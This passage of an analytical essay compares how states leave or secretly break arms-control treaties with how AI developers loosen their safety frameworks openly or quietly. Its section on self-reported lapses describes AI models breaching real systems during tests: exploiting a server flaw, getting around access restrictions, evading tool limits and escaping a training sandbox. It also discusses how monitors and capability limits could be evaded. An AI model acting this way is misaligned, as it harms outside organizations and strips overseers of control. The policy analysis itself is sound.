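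Nearly all these states had a lawful exit, so having one can't explain why some left and others cheated. The two groups differed much more in what they stood to gain from secrecy and from their rivals' restraint. But knowing how each case ended makes it easy to choose table entries that fit, and a skeptical reader could change several of them. Even if every entry were right, six cases would be too few to settle the question.

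A country's type of government, rather than its treaty's exit terms, may explain whether it leaves or cheats. All the secret cheaters in the table were dictatorships or close to it. The five countries that left were democracies, whose parliaments had to vote on leaving and would have had to pay for the mines. Finland would have had difficulty hiding a million mines from its legislators, journalists and conscripts.

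Russia's conduct in 2007 counts against the simplest version of that idea. While secretly developing the 9M729, Russia openly stopped observing another arms agreement, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, on December 12 of that year. That treaty limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, and gave members regular inspections and exchanges of data. Russia could not easily have hidden extra tank divisions from inspectors, and NATO countries were already well below their limits, so Russia had little Western restraint to lose. The model would predict this choice of openness for one treaty and secrecy for the other.

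### How often states leave, and what it costs them

A larger sample is better evidence than a handful of famous cases. Helfer's figures, given earlier, work out to about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt used a dataset built from the UN's treaty records and found 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 through 2010, but only 572 unilateral exits, or one for every 130 ratifications.

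The two counts probably differ so much because Schmidt includes only cases in which one state leaves while the others stay bound. That excludes coordinated departures such as the end of the Warsaw Pact. By either count, governments leave treaties often enough that exit is a real option.

Schmidt mainly asked what happens to a state after it leaves a treaty. Because one departure makes others more likely, he studied only the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave. For each case, he compared the treaty's other members with countries that had never joined it, measuring how often each group ratified new agreements with the departing state before and after its exit. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opens between them after the exit is the effect of leaving.

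After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. Nonmembers did not react the same way. Withdrawals are public, so nonmembers should have pulled back too if leaving simply gave a state a reputation for unreliability. Schmidt concludes that leaving damages relations with the particular countries a state had made promises to. More prominent exits did more damage. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on unrelated subjects, while exits from human rights and environmental treaties did not.

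In the model's terms, this is an estimate of the cost of exit even when a treaty permits it. A 7.9 percent drop is noticeable but not ruinous. The drop would probably have been larger if the Soviet Union had withdrawn from the BWC, a prominent security treaty whose members included the Western countries from which Brezhnev wanted credits and technology. Schmidt's case study also suggests that lawful exit has a cost. When France left a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, the other members were angry and tried to punish it, even though they had known it would leave.

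A weakness of this method is that states often leave treaties when they are already falling out with the other members, so cooperation might have declined anyway. Comparing members with nonmembers does not fully remove this problem, because a quarrel with the members would affect relations with them but not with nonmembers. The study also measures only the harm a state suffers from leaving. Judging whether a government would do better to leave or cheat would require a similar estimate of the harm from getting caught, and no comparable dataset of exposed cheaters exists.

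### Whether flexibility improves compliance

Koremenos's figures on exit clauses come from 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, chosen at random from the UN's treaty series. Random selection is a strength because scholars otherwise tend to study famous treaties, which may be unusual. But her data describe only what negotiators wrote, so they can show how many agreements let a party withdraw, not whether parties to the rest cheated more.

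Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt came closer to a test in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008). They looked at antidumping duties, extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. World trade rules let any member impose these duties, but in practice a government can do so only if it has passed a law creating the procedure. Some countries had such a law and others did not, so Kucik and Reinhardt could compare countries under the same treaty that differed in how much flexibility they could use.

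Countries with an antidumping law were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. The last result is the most relevant here because it concerns what governments did rather than what they promised. It supports the view that having a legal way out of some commitments helps a state keep the rest.

Countries that planned to join the organization were more likely to pass an antidumping law, so the law might have reflected enthusiasm for trade rather than caused it. Kucik and Reinhardt used statistical models to correct for this, and the results held. Such corrections depend on assumptions about why countries pass these laws, which the data can't fully check. Tariffs are also public, so the study doesn't show whether flexibility discourages secret breaches.

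Governments do hide their violations of human rights treaties. Several of these treaties let a government "derogate", or suspend certain rights during an emergency, if it notifies the other parties. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss studied the practice in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), using worldwide data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007.

Some human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights during an emergency if they file a notice. "Emergency and Escape: Explaining Derogations from Human Rights Treaties" (2011) found that stable democracies and countries with strong courts were the most likely to file one. It argues that a notice buys such a government time by assuring its voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. Many other governments declared emergencies and restricted rights without notifying anybody.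 A ruler who does not answer to courts or voters gains little from filing a notice.

This result gives little reason to hope that an exit clause will draw secret violators into the open. The governments that used the lawful procedure were mostly those constrained by voters and independent courts, while the governments most able to abuse people in secret tended to ignore it. The Soviet leadership faced neither free elections nor independent courts. The comparison is limited, however, because a derogation is a temporary suspension, which the BWC does not offer, and the study was designed to explain who derogates rather than whether derogation reduces abuse.

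### Cheating that nobody has found

Every dataset of treaty violations leaves out the violations that nobody discovered. In 1988, before Pasechnik defected, a researcher counting BWC violators would have had only a disputed anthrax outbreak and some American accusations as evidence against the Soviet Union, and might reasonably have listed the largest violation in the treaty's history as a doubtful case.

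Missing cases would matter less if they were missing at random, but exit clauses probably affect which cheaters are left to find. Suppose twenty states want to break a treaty. Ten are easy to watch, and each has a 50 percent chance of getting caught if it cheats. The other ten are hard to watch, and each has a 10 percent chance. If the treaty has no exit clause and all twenty cheat, outsiders will catch about six, five that are easy to watch and one that is hard to watch.

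Now suppose the treaty has an exit clause. The ten states that are easy to watch face the greatest risk of exposure, so they leave, while the others stay and cheat. Outsiders now catch about one cheater. Recorded cheating has fallen by more than 80 percent, but actual cheating has fallen by only half, so a study based on recorded cases would greatly overestimate the clause's effect. The remaining cheaters would be the states that are harder to watch, which are also the ones most like the Soviet Union.

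The opposite error is also possible. A withdrawal notice draws attention to what a state has been doing, and investigators may then find old violations they would otherwise have missed. Treaties with exit clauses would then seem to have more cheaters only because more of them were discovered.

The comparison cases have the same problem. North Korea is in the table because inspectors found undeclared plutonium, Russia because American intelligence tracked its missile tests, and Iraq because it lost a war. The table would omit a state that cheated without being caught and then quietly stopped, as well as one that considered cheating but decided to comply after looking at the exit clause.

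### States choose the clauses they live under

Even with a complete record of cheating, it would be hard to compare treaties with and without exit clauses, because negotiators do not include these clauses at random. Koremenos argues that they choose flexible terms mainly for uncertain matters. If so, those agreements are likely to run into more trouble whatever their terms. A simple comparison could therefore find more violations under treaties with exit clauses, even if the clauses were preventing some.

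Differences in who joins create a similar distortion. If strict exit clauses keep out less serious governments, as Helfer suggests, a treaty that is hard to leave will have members who are more likely to comply, and its good record will be due as much to who joined as to the clause's effect on them afterward. Both problems would make exit clauses look worse than they are, while the undiscovered cheaters in the example above would make them look better, and nobody knows which error is larger.

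Another problem is that arms control treaties are too much alike. The NPT, the BWC and the INF Treaty all let a party withdraw by citing extraordinary events, on three or six months' notice. The later bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests have similar clauses. A researcher who wanted to know how states behave under a weapons treaty with no exit would have very few to study.

The Ottawa Treaty's wartime rule comes closest to supplying the missing comparison, because it prevented Ukraine from leaving but allowed five other countries worried about Russia to leave. The five left lawfully and Ukraine broke the rules, as the safety-valve argument would predict. But the rule applied to Ukraine because Russia had invaded it, and a country under invasion needs mines more urgently than one preparing for an invasion that may never come. Even if the treaty had allowed Ukraine to leave, it might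 have laid mines without waiting out the six-month notice period.

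## Whether AI developers relax safeguards openly or quietly

An AI developer's safety framework is a published policy that names the dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and the safeguards it will apply when it finds them. These abilities include helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, protection against theft of the model, and monitoring of what the model does inside the company.

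A safety framework is one company's promise, so nobody else has to ratify it and the company can rewrite it. But some developers have made their promises depend partly on what rivals do, which makes their position a little like a treaty member's. Such a developer can keep its safeguards, weaken them openly, or weaken them quietly while claiming to follow the framework.

### What the policies allow

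OpenAI has the most explicit relaxation clause. It announced the clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a post that accompanied the policy itself, the *Preparedness Framework* dated April 15, 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements," but it must first rigorously confirm that the danger has changed.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. On September 1 it was still measuring a new model against the 2025 version, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

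Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, divides safeguards into those the company plans to apply whatever its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should apply. Anthropic writes of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The two lists differ most for models that could automate AI research. The industry list calls for security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing such a model, and for internal controls that even the company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behavior, and published reports on the results.

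Anthropic can also go ahead when it thinks AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, if it argues that its own systems add relatively little. This argument, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, is the closest thing in its policy to OpenAI's clause, though it doesn't require any particular rival to have misbehaved.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
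|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, but Anthropic argues that its own share is relatively low |
| Who decides | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, with the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors |
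| What the company must publish | An acknowledgment that it is changing its requirements | A comparison with rivals, its role in the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and the company's efforts to raise the alarm |
| Remaining limit | No meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's | No fixed limit, but Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risks |

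Anthropic's policy also contains promises that become stricter depending on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will also delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

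Other developers have used vaguer wording. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month set its highest threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model with the same ability, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe, so the standard can loosen without Meta announcing a change. Both companies wrote these passages well before the events of 2026 and were free to revise them.

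### Commitments that developers loosened in public

OpenAI's 2025 framework itself relaxed some of the company's earlier requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI replaced mandatory testing for the ability to spread disinformation with something closer to a voluntary consideration, and that the new clause about rivals had drawn criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a forum for AI safety researchers, found the new version better organized and better on the risk of models misbehaving inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment." OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause about rivals since then.

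A month later, on May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees intent on theft, from the people it had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic explained in its change log that the main danger was many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. That reasoning is sensible. Anthropic would also have had reason to change the standard if it had found the old one too hard to meet, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

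The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

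Anthropic did not accuse any competitor of having done so. In its current policy, it writes that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen." Anthropic loosened its commitment before the event that would justify loosening it. OpenAI's clause would not allow that, since OpenAI must first confirm what a rival has done. Article XIII of the BWC also refers to events that have already happened, though each party judges them for itself.

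Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Under Helfer's distinction between a lawful exit and a breach, the change looks more like an exit, because Anthropic announced before acting that it no longer promised to pause, so nobody could rely on the old promise by mistake. But Anthropic had made the promise to bind itself, and a promise it can drop when keeping it becomes burdensome binds it less.

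Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February 2026, and some of the changes tightened it. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models every three to six months. In July it loosened a provision that had entitled employees with ordinary clearance to the full reports. Now at least 200 employees get the full text, and the others get a slightly redacted version. The company recorded these changes in its change log, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on them.

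OpenAI, meanwhile, was preparing to rewrite its safety framework under more pressure. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity. Its staff had concluded this only the night before. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching such thresholds.

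OpenAI mostly became more cautious in the following weeks. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and added monitoring. In *Path to Astra*, on September 1, it classified the model as critical under the old framework and accepted that the model needed stronger safeguards. A company that changes a limit just as its product reaches it might still be suspected of wanting looser rules, and the new framework will be better evidence of whether OpenAI did.

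### Lapses that developers reported themselves

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. It reported these breaches on July 30 and September 9.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious episodes. Its model Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each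 agency but did not name the organizations.

OpenAI has also disclosed that an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. As a result, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September.

These safeguards failed even though the companies meant them to work, and nothing published suggests that anyone had decided to lower them. The Soviet violation, by contrast, was a policy. The failures are closer to the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, an accident that gave outsiders a glimpse of what was happening inside. Unlike the Soviet government, which blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, the AI companies published reports.

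Self-reporting is still incomplete evidence of candor. The Hugging Face breach and the form that Claude submitted both involved outside organizations, which might have noticed and disclosed the incidents first. A lapse that harmed nobody outside the company, such as a safety test that a hurried team skipped, would have been easier to keep quiet. The reports show that the companies disclose some embarrassing incidents, but not what share of them they disclose.

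### What outsiders have alleged

Most of the complaints since 2025 concern late or missing safety reports:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025 and published a short report on it about three weeks later. It explained that the early release was experimental. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google maintained that it was honoring its commitments.
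- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson said that it was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate one.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a published report, which researchers at rival companies criticized. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a report in August.

In each case, anyone could see on the day the model came out that the report was missing. A late report is therefore a poor way to cheat in secret. But the delay could hide something worse, because readers cannot check a test the company has not described.

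The most serious allegation concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, which the company treated as having "high" cybersecurity ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own, and that the company had not applied them. It said the release broke SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this model could do. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

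The dispute resembles arguments over the BWC, where a government can accept the facts of an accusation but deny that they are a violation. But OpenAI itself had published the rating and its reading of the rule, and the Midas Project based its complaint on them. To evade its framework quietly, OpenAI could have rated the model lower. The record fits an honest disagreement over loose drafting at least as well as it fits a deliberate breach.

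In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin 2026) covered the report and later added OpenAI's response that the team still existed. Even if the newspaper was right, OpenAI could have reorganized its staff and still done the tests. But an outsider could not have learned of such a change by reading the framework.

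### Who is released when a developer loosens openly

No AI developer has been proven to have deliberately and secretly broken its framework, but developers have publicly loosened theirs in several cases. Secret breaches may be rare because open changes are so easy, or they may be common but hard to find. A historian of the BWC writing in 1988 would have had the same difficulty telling whether secret violations were rare or just undetected.

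If Moscow had left the BWC openly, it would have given the United States a reason and a legal route to rearm. An AI developer might likewise gain from dropping its safeguards quietly, because doing so openly may free its rivals from promises that depend on its conduct.

How well quietly relaxing safeguards works depends on how the rival has written its condition. OpenAI remains bound by its requirements until it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A developer that relaxed its safeguards quietly would therefore keep OpenAI bound for as long as the change stayed hidden. This closely resembles the Soviet position, since the Americans kept their promise while they lacked proof that Moscow was breaking its own.

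By contrast, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show that their models are safe. If a competitor discloses nothing, Anthropic is not bound. To keep Anthropic bound, a cheating competitor would have to produce a convincing false safety case. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds. The condition protects Anthropic from being exploited, but it also means that the promise may seldom take effect.

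A rival's conditional promise is probably worth much less to a developer than American restraint was worth to Moscow. OpenAI and Anthropic can both rewrite their policies for reasons unrelated to competitors, whereas the United States was bound by a treaty and had destroyed its biological weapons stocks under Nixon. A developer that relaxed its safeguards quietly to keep such weak promises in force would be risking its reputation for too little gain, unless it expected the promises to delay a rival at a decisive moment.

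### Why secrecy is worth less to a developer

A company that relaxes its safeguards saves money whether or not anyone knows, whereas a biological weapon loses much of its value when the enemy knows about it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. If the company dropped the monitoring, it would get that capacity back immediately, whether or not it announced the change. In the earlier payoff model, an exit clause works best when secrecy adds little, and by that measure developers are closer to the European states that left the landmine treaty than to the Soviet Union.

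Developers sometimes have reasons to relax safeguards quietly. Announcing that it had stopped guarding against a certain kind of theft would alert potential thieves to a developer's weakness. The developer might also lose customers, employees who joined because of its safety commitments, and the goodwill of regulators. The Soviet Union valued the BWC partly as propaganda, and a safety framework is similarly useful to a company that sells itself as responsible.

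A developer can weigh these losses against the ease of changing its policy. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months. The chief executive and the officer in charge propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Unlike a state withdrawing from the convention, Anthropic doesn't have to give the others three months' notice or cite an extraordinary event. Because the policy is so easy to change, the company's leaders would seldom have reason to break it in secret.

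That reasoning applies only to people who can change the policy. An engineer who is behind schedule can't change it, but can skip a test or turn off a monitor that slows the work. As with the managers of Biopreparat, the people tempted to evade a rule may not have the authority to repeal it. The lapse could also be hidden from the company's leaders, who would then sincerely believe the company was following its published policy when it wasn't.

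### How a quiet relaxation might come out

Soviet weapons scientists could not resign and talk to a newspaper, and more than fourteen years passed before one of them reached the West, whereas an AI researcher can change employers in a week. Anthropic promises to give its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, which is a large number of people to trust with a secret. It also promises anonymous channels for reporting breaches, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

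These promises matter because employees' freedom to speak has not always been secure. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Employees who hold shares still have a financial reason not to damage the company, even when no contract forbids them from criticizing it.

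Outsiders can also test a released model. Anthropic pays independent researchers to look for ways around its filters, and anyone with an account can try. If a developer weakened the filters on a public model, someone would probably notice within days. Outsiders could not run a similar test at Stepnogorsk, where a visitor would have seen fermenters that could have been making vaccine.

But outsiders who test the product can't learn how the company guards the model against theft, or what it lets unreleased models do on its own network. The incidents of 2026 happened in these two areas. Because companies use their strongest models for research before selling them, more of the risk will move inside the companies, and the share of safeguards that outsiders can test will shrink.

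Outside audits could fill part of the gap. Anthropic must get at least one external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost no redactions. They publish their findings, including any disagreement about what the company left out. Roughly once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

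METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the METR staff involved put the likely speed-up on well-specified tasks at about a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the technology consultant Markus Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence." The public still learned much more than the American and British visitors did from their Soviet hosts in 1991, and to hide a breach, the company would have to deceive METR as well. But an auditor that depends on the company for access may hesitate to push too hard.

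### What the law adds

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

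The law gives an AI developer a reason to loosen its policy publicly rather than breach it quietly, because the company can legally change the policy if it explains the change, but can now be fined for ignoring it. The BWC had no comparable rule. Its members faced no automatic penalty for cheating but had to explain themselves publicly if they withdrew.

The law's effect depends on which promises it covers. Anthropic notes that it handles the statutory definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. OpenAI also wrote that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A company might therefore quietly drop one of those extra practices without breaching the document it wrote for regulators, and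 its main concern would then be the ban on misleading statements. The processes for assessing and reducing risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover models the company has released, but only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, though mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, and large developers must give them an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer in another department who found that a monitoring system had been disabled would have to rely on general employment law or the company's own promises. SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

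New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In Europe, duties for developers of the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine those developers since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they give their frameworks and safety reports to the Commission's AI Office and generally seek independent evaluations. Much of this information is never made public, so it helps the regulator detect a breach more than it helps rival companies do so.

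Iklé's question about what happens after detection also applies to AI developers. A fine of $1 million is trivial to a company spending billions on computing. Exposure will deter a developer only if it expects customers to leave, employees to resign or legislators to write stricter laws. None of these is certain, and the companies have had little experience of them so far.

### Limits that rivals would share

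In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something closer to an arms control agreement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30 Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, set out the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

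Altman and Brockman argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost." But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that did not. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and incident reporting, which could become the start of a system for checking.

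The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. A lower score means better prediction and usually a more capable model. Engineers often use a closely related metric, pretraining loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely share. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, where training rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

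The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. If the agreement limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

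A large training run is harder to hide than a flask of anthrax because it needs a data center big enough to show up in satellite photographs. But other companies couldn't tell from outside the building whether a model's loss had breached the limit. The public uses a model only after reinforcement learning, and a company might keep a model that broke the limit only for its own research. Inspectors would need access to training records, and given Kaplan's warning, they would also have to judge whether the company had deliberately made the loss look harmless.

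That kind of access can also help competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand." Checking the figures would mean revealing much more, perhaps including the training methods that the companies guard most closely. Coe and Vaynman describe the same obstacle in arms control, where the information that proves compliance also helps a rival. An independent inspector who reported only whether a company had passed the limit could reduce the problem, provided every company trusted the inspector.

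Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders could test a released model's general abilities fairly easily, but the speed-up of research is much harder to measure. Anthropic revised its own threshold for it in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." If an agreement used this measure, a company could pass the limit while honestly believing that it had not, and a dishonest company could claim to believe the same.

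An effective agreement would also give developers a stronger motive to cheat than they have now. A company that quietly weakens its safeguards today gains little from its rivals' restraint, because they have promised so little. If the other leading developers stopped at an agreed limit, a company that secretly went past it would have no competitors beyond that point. It would keep that advantage only while the others believed it had stopped.
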